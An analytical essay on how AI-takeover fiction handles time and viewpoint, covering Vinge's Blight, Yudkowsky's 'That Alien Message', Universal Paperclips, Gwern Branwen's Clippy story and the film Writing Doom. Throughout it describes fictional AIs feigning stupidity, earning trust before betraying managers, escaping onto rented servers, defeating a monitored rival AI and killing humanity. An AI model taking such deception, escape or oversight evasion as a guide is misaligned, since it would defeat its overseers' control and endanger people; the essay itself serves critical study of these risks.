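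The frigate needs three more seconds before it can jump to another part of space. The Blight has no weapons on the ground, but it breaks into the ship's computers from a distance with milliseconds to spare. It cannot stop the jump, which now depends on a mechanical process, and the attempted jump destroys the ship. On the bridge, people's eyes widen and a scream begins. The freighter makes its own jump and escapes, and the Blight scarcely notices. The units of time then grow longer again, because the Blight has to build ships and transmitters, which takes minutes and hours.

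Vinge spends about 330 words on the frigate's last three seconds. At 240 words a minute, a reader needs roughly 80 seconds for them, so he has stretched the time almost thirtyfold. That would not come close to filling a second act, but it is enough for a scene. (Vinge keeps his times within the sentences, whereas Gwern Branwen's later short story puts them in clock headings.)

The people have no time to act in this scene, so the Blight has to be its protagonist. An electronic edition of the novel includes Vinge's working notes, where he reluctantly accepts this: "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!" In another note, he plans the frigate's explosion as "slow and fast".

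The viewpoint affects how superhuman the Blight seems. The narrator describes the Blight's reactions to the narrow escape using words such as elation, horror and relief, and warns that it feels things "more, and less" than a human might. By the essay's standard, this is closer to a weakly superhuman mind than a strong one. It thinks extremely fast, but a reader can follow its thoughts and even share its fright.

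### The Zones of Thought

In his introduction to a later edition of the novel, the critic John Clute points out that the expedition is wiped out more or less instantly, and that six hundred pages of increasing suspense follow (Clute, 2020, *Introduction*). Vinge needed a reason why the Blight could not finish off everyone else just as quickly, so he invented a law of physics that limits how well minds can work in different regions of the galaxy, called the Zones of Thought.

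| Zone | Position | What is possible there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | The core of the galaxy | Hardly any intelligence |
| Slow Zone | Around the Depths, including Earth | Human intelligence, but no self-aware AI and no travel faster than light |
| Beyond | Further out | Self-aware AI, and travel and messages faster than light |
| Transcend | The outermost region | Superintelligences, known as Powers |

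SF Encyclopedia places some superhuman AI in the Beyond, while *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, places superintelligence only in the Transcend. In both accounts, a machine traveling inward loses more of its ability than a living brain does. The characters do not know whether the Zones are natural or artificial.

Vinge did not offer any of this as a prediction. In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009), McCauley raised the Zones as a possible explanation for why we see no advanced aliens, and Vinge replied that they were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011), Walton likewise explains that Vinge developed the Zones so he could write about people who had not had a Singularity. The novel turns the future wall described in his essay into a border in space, with billions of years of history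 on the near side for a storyteller to use. The team in the prologue gets into trouble by working just across that border.

The freighter flees inward to the Bottom of the Beyond, close to the Slow Zone, and lands on a planet whose doglike inhabitants, the Tines, live in packs that each share one mind. Their technology is roughly medieval. The Tines kill Sjana and Arne almost at once, and the couple's two children end up on opposite sides of a local war. The freighter holds a hidden device, Countermeasure, that may be able to destroy the Blight. A second ship sets out to find it, carrying Ravna Bergsndot, who works for an interstellar communications company, and Pham Nuwen, a man whom a friendly Power has rebuilt from remains in a wrecked spaceship.

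In the upper regions the Blight remains as fast as it was in the prologue. It kills the friendly Power in a surprise attack and takes over several civilisations. But it has to send a fleet down to the Bottom to reach the freighter, and there its ships are slow and its machines comparatively stupid. The slow pursuit gives Ravna and Pham time to make mistakes, quarrel and change their plans. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge recalls realising that their flight must take many months, although he had written only a few scenes aboard the ship. He filled the gaps with summaries, which turned out to be easy because a novelist can compress this part of the story in the usual way.

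The limit on speed lifts briefly at the climax. In Chapter 41, the enemy fleet is 45 hours away when Pham begins to guide Countermeasure. This first draws faster physics down towards the planet, much as the sea draws back from a coast before a tsunami, so the enemy ships speed up and are now barely two hours away. The Slow Zone then spreads outward by thousands of light years, destroying the Blight but also ruining thousands of civilisations and killing trillions. Pham dies, and the other humans are stranded on the Tines' planet.

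Vinge lets people win without having them outthink a superintelligence. The Blight makes a mistake in letting the freighter go, but the prologue explains that something other than the humans gave it blind spots long ago. The plan to get Countermeasure out also comes from the two programs hiding in the network. SF Encyclopedia calls humanity "a very minor player" in this galaxy. The people carry a weapon to the right place and protect the man who can use it, which is a more believable task than beating Skynet with rifles.

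But the solution depends on the Zones and Countermeasure. Without the Zones, the Blight could have followed the freighter at full speed, and without Countermeasure, the children's escape would only have postponed its victory. The real world may have no equivalent of either. Nobody knows of a region where physics would make a hostile AI stupid but leave people able to think, and we have no reason to expect that an earlier superintelligence has left a working weapon against it.

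Some of the limits in the prologue are real. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and machinery takes time to build. The speed of light would hardly matter on Earth, since light could circle the planet in less than a seventh of a second. Construction could take much longer, as it does in Yudkowsky's scenario, but an AI that could hide the work could finish it before anyone had a reason to run.

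## "That Alien Message" and Universal Paperclips, told from the faster side

Vinge told the frigate's last three seconds from the Blight's point of view. A writer who keeps to the machine's point of view for a whole work can give the story a second act, because a fast mind faces obstacles and has time to try something, fail and try again. It may know almost nothing about the people who run it, it needs them to do any physical work, and it has to hide how clever it is from them.

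Eliezer Yudkowsky built a short story on this reversal in 2008, and the game designer Frank Lantz built a browser game on it in 2017. (Gwern Branwen's story also uses it, in its AI's inner monologue.)

### Humanity as the fast mind

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky puts the human race in the AI's place without telling the reader. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker. Every 1.005 seconds, another star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The stars are scattered across the galaxy, but something has timed the changes so that their light reaches Earth at regular intervals. When brighter and dimmer are read as ones and zeros, the sequence nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, like the rows of a picture. The flickering stops after seven weeks and about four million bits.

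Scientists work on this one picture for ten years, after which two theories remain. The picture either shows objects in a five-dimensional space or encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step according to simple rules. A second picture then arrives and fits the first theory but none of the leading versions of the second. The third picture, ten years later, forces a major revision of the physics, but by the fifth people can predict almost exactly what they will see. They are watching a film of another universe at one frame per decade, and they have worked out much of its physics from the first few frames. The plot resembles many stories about research, with rival theories, a dead end and a breakthrough.

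Yudkowsky then interrupts the story to answer people who say there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. He agrees, but thinks the limit is far higher than they imagine. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Twenty ideal bits could therefore pick one possibility out of a million, and the first picture alone has four million bits, although many are redundant. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

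When the story resumes, the narrator calls its people "us". After thousands of years of frames, they can see creatures with tentacles moving objects around and making signs, apparently to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that their universe is a simulation on the aliens' computer and that the aliens are not very bright. They plan to talk the aliens into letting them out, and to pretend to be stupid in the meantime.

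Another million years pass before the aliens explain how to reply. By then most of humanity is frozen, and a crew of nine geniuses runs the Earth. A hundred million more people are born into that crew, grow old and are frozen too before the plan begins. The crew studies the aliens' psychology, gains access to their version of the internet and learns more from their physics papers than the aliens had. It then tricks some laboratories and one person into making the first of several generations of tiny machines. The humans can now act in the aliens' world, but the story ends almost at once, and Yudkowsky doesn't describe what they do to the aliens.

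### The two clocks

The takeover lasts three of the aliens' days, counted from their first attempt to communicate, and half a billion years for the humans. If an alien day has 86,400 seconds, like a day on Earth, three days make 259,200 seconds:

500,000,000 years ÷ 259,200 seconds ≈ 1,900 years per second

The humans therefore live about 61 billion times as fast as the aliens. The prisoner in Vinge's essay lives through a year in about 32 seconds of the jailers' time, while Yudkowsky's humans live through one in half a millisecond of the aliens' time.

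The same ratio converts the other steps. Yudkowsky gives both figures for the whole takeover and one figure for each of the rest.

| Step | Aliens' clock | Humans' clock |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to learn how to reply | About 9 minutes | A million years |
| Studying the aliens and gaining internet access | 30 minutes | About 3.5 million years |
| Learning how the aliens' network works | 5 minutes | About 580,000 years |
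| Working out how the aliens' equivalent of proteins fold | A twentieth of a second | About a century |
| Whole takeover | 3 days | 500 million years |

The first four steps take about 44 minutes of alien time, or one per cent of the three days. Most of the rest presumably goes on laboratory work and deliveries, which happen at the aliens' pace however fast the humans think.

Rational Animations' animated version, *That Alien Message* (2024), makes this division explicit. In the script, which Arthur Frost wrote and Yudkowsky reviewed, a million years of human work take barely three alien hours. The humans then wait three more days for the aliens to finish making the proteins. Frost's humans live only about a hundred years per alien second, against 1,900 in the original, but in both versions people are born, grow old and die while an alien finishes a sentence.

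A writer telling the story from the faster side has far too much time to cover and must compress it. Yudkowsky gives more words to the first seventy years than to the half billion years that follow.

The aliens see very little of this. They show some simple pictures to the humans in their simulation, teach them a word and chat with them for half an hour. The humans seem harmless enough that the aliens connect them to the internet. If an alien pauses for two seconds, the humans have nearly four thousand years to draft their next remark. The aliens "never suspected a thing", and if one of them told the story, it would describe a dull experiment and then a catastrophe with no apparent cause.

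### Universal Paperclips and the click that ends human control

Lantz, who directs the Game Center at New York University, released *Universal Paperclips* as a free browser game in October 2017. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, two million people played it. It is a "clicker", a game in which the player presses a button to raise a number, then spends the proceeds on raising it faster. Lantz took the theme from a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The superintelligence turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

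In Universal Paperclips, the player is the AI and starts with zero paperclips and a button marked "Make Paperclip". The player sets a price, sells the clips, and buys wire and soon machines that make clips automatically. Human managers give the AI more processors and memory as they come to trust it, so the player does good works to earn that trust. Curing male baldness earns 20 points of Trust, and achieving world peace earns 12. A critic for Vice describes how the player can run out of wire with no money to buy more and have to beg the managers for cash, or can create so much demand that shortages cut the firm's income. The player eventually bribes the managers.

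All this is preparation, although a new player may think it is the whole game. One of the later projects is a fleet of HypnoDrones, which the game calls "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". Once they are ready, the player can release them for 100 points of Trust. One click puts the whole world under the AI's control. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* points out that Lantz never reveals how the drones do it. Nobody fights back, and Yudkowsky has praised the game for this, since a smart AI would not release the drones before they were ready and would not need a long war.

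Lantz planned the betrayal from the beginning. In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, he explained that the player would do amazing things to prove its loyalty, then throw all of it "under the bus" at the first opportunity. In an interview a year later, Y Combinator's *Frank Lantz* (2018), he said the player no longer needs the managers and will "brush them aside".

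In Universal Paperclips, the AI's strike against humanity takes one click. A player writing for HackerNoon finished the whole game in four hours and five minutes. The strike comes at the end of the first of three stages, so most of the story happens after humanity has lost. Lantz gives no dates, and the game's counters run in real time, but the story must last far longer than the game because nothing could cross the universe in an afternoon.

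After the click, the "Business" panel disappears, along with the money, the price of a clip and public demand. Factories now cost paperclips. The game's code, which anyone can read in a browser, has a variable called "humanFlag". When it is zero, the player pays for new processors with gifts from its own swarm of drones instead of with human trust.

A new line gives the available matter as about six octillion grams, roughly the mass of the Earth. That figure includes people, but the game doesn't count them separately. In one screen that 50 Years of Text Games reproduces, the drones collect 4.8 quadrillion grams a second. At that rate, they would collect the mass of everyone alive in 2017 in about a tenth of a second.

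In the third stage, the player sends self-replicating probes into space. No humans are left to oppose the AI, so Lantz makes some of its own probes the enemy. The probes work better if the player gives them more Trust, as the managers once did for the player, but some of them then stop caring about paperclips. Lantz calls this "value drift" and the rebels Drifters. They attack the loyal probes by the thousand and later by the billion. Because they began as the same machines, they can put up the fight that humans could not. On another of the reproduced screens, the player has lost 5.9 octillion probes to drift and 1.16 octillion in combat, out of nearly 78 octillion.

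The player eventually wins, and when almost all the matter in the universe is gone, the Emperor of Drift sends a message offering exile in a new world, where the player can start the game again. A player who refuses has to dismantle the drones, factories and computers for their material. The panels vanish one by one until only the paperclips, the first button and 92 inches of wire remain.

### Siding with the winner

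Readers usually side with the characters whose efforts they follow, and here those characters are carrying out the takeover. Yudkowsky's humans are curious, patient and in danger, and their captors are dim. Frost strengthens the effect by adding a speech about the risk that the aliens will switch the simulation off. Many readers will want the plan to work, although in a real AI takeover they would be in the aliens' position. In the comments under the original story, one reader asked whether the people of Earth were supposed to be the AI, and another said they were "completely caught off guard" by the ending.

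*Universal Paperclips* produces more mixed feelings. Vice's critic felt slightly scared while cackling at the game's audacity. The critic mentions the conversion of humanity in only half a sentence, but felt fear and grief at the very end, when they had to take apart the AI's own machinery.

The game makes this easy because the victims never appear. The critic lists what Lantz leaves out, including the daily life of people who have been made to want absurd numbers of paperclips and the last stands of civilisations that the probes dismantle. The player sees only numbers. Yudkowsky does show his aliens holding up a rock and trying to teach, but he stops before anything happens to them. A person could finish both works without picturing a single death. Cameron, by contrast, shows the victims dying in Sarah's playground nightmare in *Terminator 2*.

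### A human mind in the machine

The fast mind in *That Alien Message* is also human in every respect except its speed. Its members work in teams, argue about theories and worry about being shut down. By Vinge's standard it is only weakly superhuman. Yudkowsky even has to stop his characters from building an AI of their own, which would soon have replaced them. The hardware melts whenever they try, and he admits in brackets that he needs this to keep human beings in the story. In Chen (2014), *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Bostrom complains that people in general picture superintelligent machines as very clever maths nerds. The people of Yudkowsky's Earth fit that description fairly well.

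One of the story's first commenters thought that its argument depended heavily on the fast thinkers being a human civilization. If Einstein were uploaded to a fast computer and shown one frame every ten years, the commenter wrote, he would go mad and die. Yudkowsky's geniuses manage because they have a whole world of mathematics, experience and company. The objection is weaker for an AI trained on human writing, which would begin with much of that knowledge. It still applies to the claim about the webcam and the apple, where the machine has no other information.

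Lantz keeps the human reasoning but replaces the motive. He told Y Combinator that players are intelligent people who become "completely and utterly entranced" by a goal nobody has any reason to want outside the game. He wanted them to feel what it is like to be the AI in Bostrom's thought experiment. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer 2019) argues that players of such games learn to think like the computer, although player and computer also "withdraw from each other". Rhizome's writer felt less like the AI than like an amateur researcher lending it a share of a computer.

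The game also distorts the AI's motive, because the player always knows what the goal is and where it came from. This suggests that the danger lies in giving a machine a foolish order. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has said that in his original idea, people give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans. A factory owner could avoid giving a foolish order by choosing it more carefully, but that would not stop the AI from settling on a different goal.

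The Drifters show that even a story with the AI as protagonist still needs conventional drama. Lantz supplied a rebellion, a war and a defeated emperor with a farewell speech. The novelist Charles Yu, whom 50 Years of Text Games quotes on the game, doubted that a real machine takeover would have any of these: "there's no reason to think it will resemble a story at all."

### Making the gap felt

A defender of the device can reply that the reversal is its purpose. In *The Terminator*, Reese mentions the microsecond in one line of dialogue, and the audience has to take his word for it. Yudkowsky's readers follow the fast side through the years between two frames, so they know what it can do in an instant before they learn who the slow side is. On this view the misplaced sympathy is useful, because readers approve of a patient, well-hidden plan and then discover that people like them are its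 target. At least one person reacted to Frost's script this way, commenting that if it was about the risk from AI, "yes, I'm terrified."

The reply works less well for *Universal Paperclips*, where the player is no faster than anyone else. Players wait for counters to fill, and the human managers never seem slow because they never appear. The game is better at conveying growth. Lantz told PCGamesInsider.biz that clicker games turn exponential growth into something "you can hold in your fingers", and a player who starts at one clip per click sees the rate rise to quadrillions per second. That growth helps explain why the humans cannot catch up after the click, but not why they noticed nothing before it.

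Both works also rely on the audience to step back and think about which side they have been on. Lantz hopes players will fall into the game and then "lean back from it". When Y Combinator's interviewer asked whether the average player learns such things from games, Lantz answered, "Maybe I'm painting a picture of something that's not really happening." One reader of *That Alien Message* gave up three-quarters of the way through and finished it only after seeing another reader's comment about the ending.

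## A short story by Gwern Branwen told by the clock

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Branwen, 2022) follows an AI from a routine experiment to the end of humanity under nine headings, which run from "1 Second" to "1 Century". The headings give readers a single clock to follow, whereas readers of "That Alien Message" have to convert between two.

Branwen is an essayist who closely follows machine-learning research. He wanted to imagine a "hard takeoff", meaning a very fast one, using only the kinds of neural network and the effects of scale that researchers already knew about in 2022. Many of the technical phrases link to research papers. The title refers to Clippy, the cartoon paperclip in Microsoft Office that used to interrupt people with offers of help. Branwen's AI is also called Clippy, which connects it to the paperclip thought experiment behind *Universal Paperclips*.

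### From a routine run to an escape

A researcher at MoogleBook is working on HQU, a system that starts with random programs, then repeatedly selects and modifies the ones that score best on a huge range of tasks. A reviewer has asked for more data, so the researcher starts one more run and goes out to the bars. The run is below the size at which an international agreement requires a month's notice and approval from an ethics board.

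At three in the morning, HQU suddenly acquires a concept of itself as an agent in a world. It finds an old dialogue in its training text with an evil AI called Clippy, whose history resembles its own, and puts the probability that it is Clippy at perhaps 0.001 per cent. It works out that a Clippy in control of the world could set its own reward as high as it liked, and even a tiny chance of so large a reward begins to affect its choices. HQU starts to do what Clippy would do, treats its own behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy, and raises the probability to 0.1 per cent. Before the researcher wakes, it has broken into a badly written website and copied itself to a rented server, and from then on Branwen calls it Clippy.

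### Where the words go

A hand count, excluding captions, gives about 8,050 words. The table treats each heading as the length of time the text under it covers, and uses a reading speed of 240 words a minute, the same as for Vinge's frigate.

| Heading | Words | Reading time | Speed of the telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Second | 546 | 2 min 17 s | Stretched about 137 times |
| 1 Minute | 311 | 1 min 18 s | Stretched about 1.3 times |
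| 1 Hour | 382 | 1 min 36 s | Compressed about 38 times |
| 1 Day | 2,056 | 8 min 34 s | Compressed about 170 times |
| 1 Week | 4,629 | 19 min 17 s | Compressed about 520 times |
| 1 Month | 126 | 32 s | Compressed about 82,000 times |
| 1 Year | 0 | 0 | Omitted |
| 1 Decade | 0 | 0 | Omitted |
| 1 Century | 0 | 0 | Omitted |

The whole story takes a little over half an hour to read at this speed. *Clippy²*, a post on the discussion site Scanalyst, gives the reading time as less than half an hour, plus weeks for anyone who follows all the links.

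Hardly anything happens in the first row, although it looks like extreme slow motion. Branwen uses that one second to explain HQU, the international agreement and the researcher's grudge against his reviewer. Genette would have called most of this a descriptive pause. The headings make such a long pause possible, because readers who have just read "1 Second" know that almost no time has passed, however long the narrator digresses. A novelist who puts the times in the sentences, as Vinge does, has to keep reminding readers how much time has passed.

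After that the story speeds up with every heading, as the units of time grow by factors of 60, 60, 24 and 7. The last three headings have no text between them, and the words "The End?" follow. These are ordinary omissions, except that Branwen labels them. He doesn't explain why he left them blank. Perhaps nobody is left whose year he could describe, or perhaps he has reached Vinge's wall.

The week takes up 57 per cent of the text, and Branwen divides it into eight named days.

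| Day | Words | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 246 | Clippy steals money through a flaw in a new cryptocurrency |
| Saturday | 225 | It rents computers under false identities |
| Sunday | 880 | It spreads to about a billion devices |
| Monday | 1,528 | It turns people against each other online and destroys a rival AI |
| Tuesday | 344 | It gets into a private supercomputer and starts training a successor |
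| Wednesday | 54 | A few people realise what is happening |
| Thursday | 56 | People shut down parts of the internet, and the successor, Clippy2, starts up |
| Friday | 1,296 | Clippy2 overtakes the best human minds and people die |

People discover the AI on Wednesday and respond with a shutdown on Thursday. In a conventional film, the discovery and counter-attack would fill most of the second act, but here they take 110 words. The shutdown helps Clippy on balance, since it stops the companies that obey the rules and leaves many smaller networks running.

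Branwen also gives very little space to the strike. He spends much of the second Friday explaining how much computing power Clippy has gained. He then describes, in general terms, swarms of tiny machines that can consume human bodies, and lists the reckless things people do with nuclear weapons, but he never shows anyone dying in a scene. The sentence "The deaths, however, are real" appears in brackets at the end of a mock-philosophical passage about whether Clippy2 truly thinks.

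### The researcher who misses everything

The closest thing to a human main character is the researcher, whom Branwen never names. After the second heading he appears mostly in brackets. He wakes in the night, suddenly panicking about whether he chose the right settings for the run and whether the logs have enough space, then tells himself that nobody will blame him and goes back to sleep. He is still asleep when HQU copies itself out, and he sleeps through his alarm.

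By Sunday a hacker has drained a cryptocurrency the researcher dabbled in, leaving it worthless, but a leading conference has accepted his paper. The hacker is presumably the program he started on Thursday evening. On Monday he means to finish some leftover work from the paper, but he spends the day arguing online about whether the United States should intervene in Portugal, and is annoyed that even his husband thinks the other side may have a point. That same day, Clippy is running huge numbers of fake accounts to distract and divide people. A single copy can write a reply every second, enough to keep 3,600 people arguing at one reply an hour each. Branwen doesn't mention the researcher again, though more than a quarter of the story remains.

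The researcher is closer to the cause than anyone alive but learns nothing, unlike Reese in *The Terminator*, who understands everything and has to convince others. Each bracketed passage shows him near the danger and busy with something else, which creates the kind of suspense Hitchcock described, where the audience knows about a bomb and the characters don't. The passages also show what a takeover might look like from outside until the last few days: a bad investment, a good result at work and an unusually stupid argument.

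In Branwen's story, someone watching the graphs at three in the morning would have seen HQU's breakthrough only as a small bump, lost in the usual noise. The company has no auditor, who might have wondered why such a successful program suddenly scored zero after one very long attempt.

### Clippy's fear and a slow alarm

After escaping, Clippy doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. It could improve its chances by hiding for years or even decades if the escape has gone unnoticed, but otherwise hiding could be fatal, because only one copy of it exists. The only person who could have raised the alarm is in bed, but Clippy imagines that investigators are already tracing it.

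The choice comes down to a simple comparison. Write *p* for the probability that somebody has noticed, *h* for Clippy's chance of winning after years of undisturbed hiding, and *r* for its chance if it rushes. Assume that hiding always fails if somebody has noticed. Clippy should then rush only when

r > (1 − p) × h

With invented values of 90 per cent for *r* and 99 per cent for *h*, *p* would have to be above about 9 per cent. Clippy is almost certain that nobody has noticed, but it rushes anyway because it is not completely sure and "the rewards are enormous". A slow victory would bring enormous rewards too, so their size is a reason to hurry only if delay reduces them. Branwen has Clippy regret every nanosecond without its maximum reward, but only later. He calls the decision Clippy's biggest mistake, though an understandable one.

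Branwen needs Clippy to make this mistake, because if it hid for twenty years, nothing visible would happen in that time. Wilson had a similar need in *Robopocalypse* and made Archos careless, whereas Branwen gives Clippy a reason to hurry that readers can find convincing.

A more evenly matched contest begins on Monday, when computers at American national laboratories detect strange behavior in markets and on social media, and a government AI called LevAIthan begins to wake up. LevAIthan is perhaps a hundred times the size of a run of HQU. Its designers worried about this kind of danger, so they built it from many smaller models, none as capable as a person, which can communicate only in forms that people can read. They occasionally replace one of the models with a human so that the others cannot pass secret messages, which makes LevAIthan safe but also slow.

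By late that day LevAIthan has understood enough to send its overseers a summary: "push the big red button now, you monkeys". The middle managers who read it have no authority to push the button, but they can check for a false alarm, so they start a second run and begin to audit gigabytes of messages from the first. Meanwhile Clippy, which has been modelling its rival, attacks the site with hijacked drones, bomb threats and lawsuits, and the laboratory's emergency systems cut LevAIthan off permanently.

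For a few hundred words, Branwen's story has a capable opponent and an uncertain result. As with the Drifters in *Universal Paperclips*, the opponent is another machine. The humans also play a part, because someone has finally discovered the danger that readers already knew about and reported it, and they have to decide whether to believe the report. They choose the cautious course, which would almost always be right but is wrong here.

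### A machine that thinks aloud in English

Branwen writes that the usual methods for seeing inside a neural network mostly fail on HQU. His readers, however, can follow its thoughts through an inner monologue in plain English, full of puns and film quotations, in which HQU asks itself "What Would Clippy Do?" Anyone at MoogleBook who could read those thoughts would have stopped the run at once.

The monologue makes the AI a character, as the human crew does in "That Alien Message", but it may also suggest that a dangerous system would have thoughts like these, in words that an inspector could find. Even Clippy2, which has surpassed human minds, reasons in a way that anyone can follow. Under "1 Month", it concludes that intelligent life elsewhere is unlikely, but it can't be completely sure and the rewards are astronomical, so it launches the remaining nuclear missiles, apparently to send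 something into space. It hurried on the first night because of almost exactly the same argument, in nearly the same words.

On the second Friday the narrator suddenly insists that Clippy2 cannot really think and only "fake-thinks". A reader, fiso64, asked whether Branwen meant this seriously in the comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who work on AI safety write. Branwen replied that he was making fun of people who say that AI can never "really" do something. He argued that if a system can fold proteins or fly fleets of drones without consciousness, then consciousness has no bearing on whether it is safe. Russell made a similar point when he called consciousness a red herring.

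Other readers doubted the reasoning in the monologue. One asked why HQU should care about future rewards. As this reader understood it, training strengthens whatever actions have earned rewards in the past, which need not produce a mind that plans to collect as many rewards as possible. Another, mlogan, pointed out that HQU could just as well have read about a well-behaved AI and decided that it was one. It had little to lose by trying good behaviour first, since it could still have become Clippy later. Another reader, Algon, answered that HQU already has a fairly good idea of what its reward is, and that seizing power is likely to bring more of it. These objections are easy to miss on a first reading because the monologue moves between thoughts as a person would, which makes it persuasive even where a step is missing.

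One reader who found HQU's change into Clippy very implausible was still nervous enough to ask whether Branwen could keep the story out of search engines, in case a real AI read it. Another, iceman, filled a long comment with mock propaganda for a friendlier fictional AI based on *My Little Pony*, apparently also meant for a future AI to read.

### Lucky breaks and research papers

Clippy needs a remarkable run of luck. HQU happens to find an exceptionally good design, and Branwen suggests several possible causes without choosing one. The dialogue about Clippy gets past a filter. HQU has live access to the internet, one website has a weakness it can exploit, and the alarms that should detect the escape fail. Clippy then finds a cryptocurrency to rob, a single software flaw that gives it access to a billion devices, and a private supercomputer with poor security.

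That makes eight breaks. If the plot needed all eight, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance, the whole sequence would have about a 17 per cent chance. If each had a 50 per cent chance, the figure would be 0.4 per cent. Each added detail makes that exact story less likely, even though it makes the story feel more like a forecast.

The multiplication understates Clippy's chances, because Clippy could have robbed somebody else or looked for another flaw. Branwen answered a critic this way, saying that Clippy needs only some method that works. But a plot can follow only one route, so readers may mistake that route for the prediction. They may also think that refuting one step shows there is no danger.

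The links make the story seem even more like a forecast. Branwen's website hides them until the reader reaches the end. He explained in the comments that he wanted people to think the jargon was made up when they first read the story, then go back and discover the research behind it. He admitted that he might be greatly overestimating how many would reread it, and another commenter guessed that skimmers would outnumber people who read it twice by ten to one.

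Some readers who did check the links were unconvinced. LGS complained that many do not support the claims attached to them, and gave the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Branwen cites it where HQU learns to search through possible moves inside its own network, but MuZero's designers built the search in by hand. nostalgebraist replied that MuZero's network trains on the results of that search, so it might learn to do some searching itself. LGS answered that the MuZero paper contains no evidence that it does. Jiro called the links a "Gish gallop", a debater's trick of making so many weak arguments that nobody can answer them all. Several people thought this unfair, and one observed that the links support successive steps of a single argument.

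The most damaging complaint came from a reader who already knew many of the papers and took them seriously. After reading the opening several times, this person still could not work out how HQU was built. HQU contains one learning process inside another, and the reader could not tell which of them held the picture of the world that becomes Clippy, or whether that picture would survive from one task to the next. Each reference might be sound, but the story didn't make clear how they fit together. The complaint is fair because a story that promises a takeoff from known methods should explain how those methods combine to produce it, and this one is vaguest about the leap to self-awareness, on which everything else depends.

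A cryptography researcher raised a smaller objection, to the flaw that Clippy uses on the first Friday. He wrote that the systems involved do not use the kind of arithmetic Branwen blames, because it would make them far too slow. Branwen replied that he knew this and had chosen the error deliberately, since cryptocurrency projects make absurd mistakes all the time. That is reasonable for a plot, but it means this part of the story depends more on human foolishness than on the research. The researcher also hoped that nobody would generalise from fictional evidence. Branwen agreed that fiction is only entertainment and said he hoped people would learn from the references.

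A reader called Davidmanheim defended the story on different grounds. He wrote that it was meant to show that nearly every objection to the idea of AI becoming unsafe fails, whether or not this particular disaster is likely. But Branwen decides which alarms go off, so while his story can describe how a safeguard might fail, readers need other evidence to judge how often one would.

### A hard takeoff that lasts a week

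Even with all this luck, Clippy needs about eight days to get from the start of the run to the end of human control, because it has to raise money, rent computers and train a successor. In the Monday section, Branwen gives its learning speed as up to 31.7 years per second. That figure is the total for a billion machines that each learn at about the ordinary pace, so it is not comparable to the speed of Yudkowsky's humans. Combining what the machines have learned also takes several hours each time.

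Those delays give Branwen room for a plot and for warning signs. Markets move strangely, people start to study a new worm on the internet, and somebody eventually takes a copy of Clippy apart. A fast takeoff that lasted only a few hours might leave no clues that anyone had time to interpret, though readers of the story could conclude that even the fastest takeoff would leave several days of them.

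Several people in the LessWrong discussion thought the week was far too short. One asked what Clippy could do after capturing the internet, since making anything new still requires factories and people to build them. By attacking openly, it also risked a panic in which humans shut everything down. PoignardAzur added that people could switch off the main internet exchanges and data centres within minutes. Branwen replied that critics kept forgetting that Clippy could also start a nuclear war and artificial plagues. He wrote that Russia had spent about a decade trying to gain even a partial ability to switch off the internet in one country. Computers alone would also need much less electricity than a whole civilisation, and with people gone Clippy would have plenty of time to find it.

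PoignardAzur accepted that Clippy could kill everyone but doubted that it could survive for long afterwards. It would have to rebuild mining, refining, power generation and computer maintenance from rubble, using only existing robots, and for at least the first few months any break in the supply chain could destroy it. This is close to the AI Impacts objection to a world where everyone drops dead. Such a struggle would be long and its result uncertain, and it would fall under the headings "1 Year" and "1 Decade", which Branwen left blank.

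## Writing Doom, where television writers set the story before the takeover

Gwern Branwen gave Clippy a reason to hurry, because an AI that hid for twenty years would have left him nothing to describe. In Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024), executives have told five television writers to make an artificial superintelligence (ASI) the villain of their drama's next season. The writers look for a weakness they could give the ASI but can't find one they believe in, so they set their story before the AI exists.

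Shepherd mostly edits and directs factual films. She made *Writing Doom* for a contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute wanted works that would explain to the public what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. According to the institute's contest page, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), nine judges chose from more than 180 entries. The institute had planned five prizes of $10,000 and added a grand prize of $20,000 for Shepherd. The film came out on 24 October 2024 and lasts 27 minutes. Its only takeover happens in a game that the writers play.

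### Why the villain is impossible to defeat

The fictional series follows the British intelligence services as they deal with near-future technologies. Jerry, the head writer, has worked on the show from the start and distrusts anything that sounds like science fiction. Max, a doctoral student in machine learning, has just joined because fans who liked his story about the show signed a petition to get him hired. The others are Gail, the technology consultant, Anders, who studied international relations, and Mimi, the youngest.

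The writers begin with AI they already know, suggesting chatbots that put office workers out of a job and autonomous weapons. Max objects that none of these is a superintelligence. He argues that the villain in such stories is the person using the technology, whereas an ASI would be the villain itself. Jerry thinks such a villain would be too easy to defeat, and Max answers that it would be "impossible to defeat". Shepherd called this exchange the main gist of the film in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024). She assumed that most viewers would start on Jerry's side, thinking that someone could just turn the machine off.

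One of the writers then compares the problem to writing a film about ants. An ASI would be as far above people as people are above ants, and nobody could make humans the villain of such a film. A colleague is fairly sure that the animated comedy *Antz* (1998) did that. The reply is that it did, but its makers gave the ants human-level intelligence to compensate. The villain of *Antz* is actually an ant, a general who plots against his own colony, and humans appear only briefly, as an impersonal hazard.

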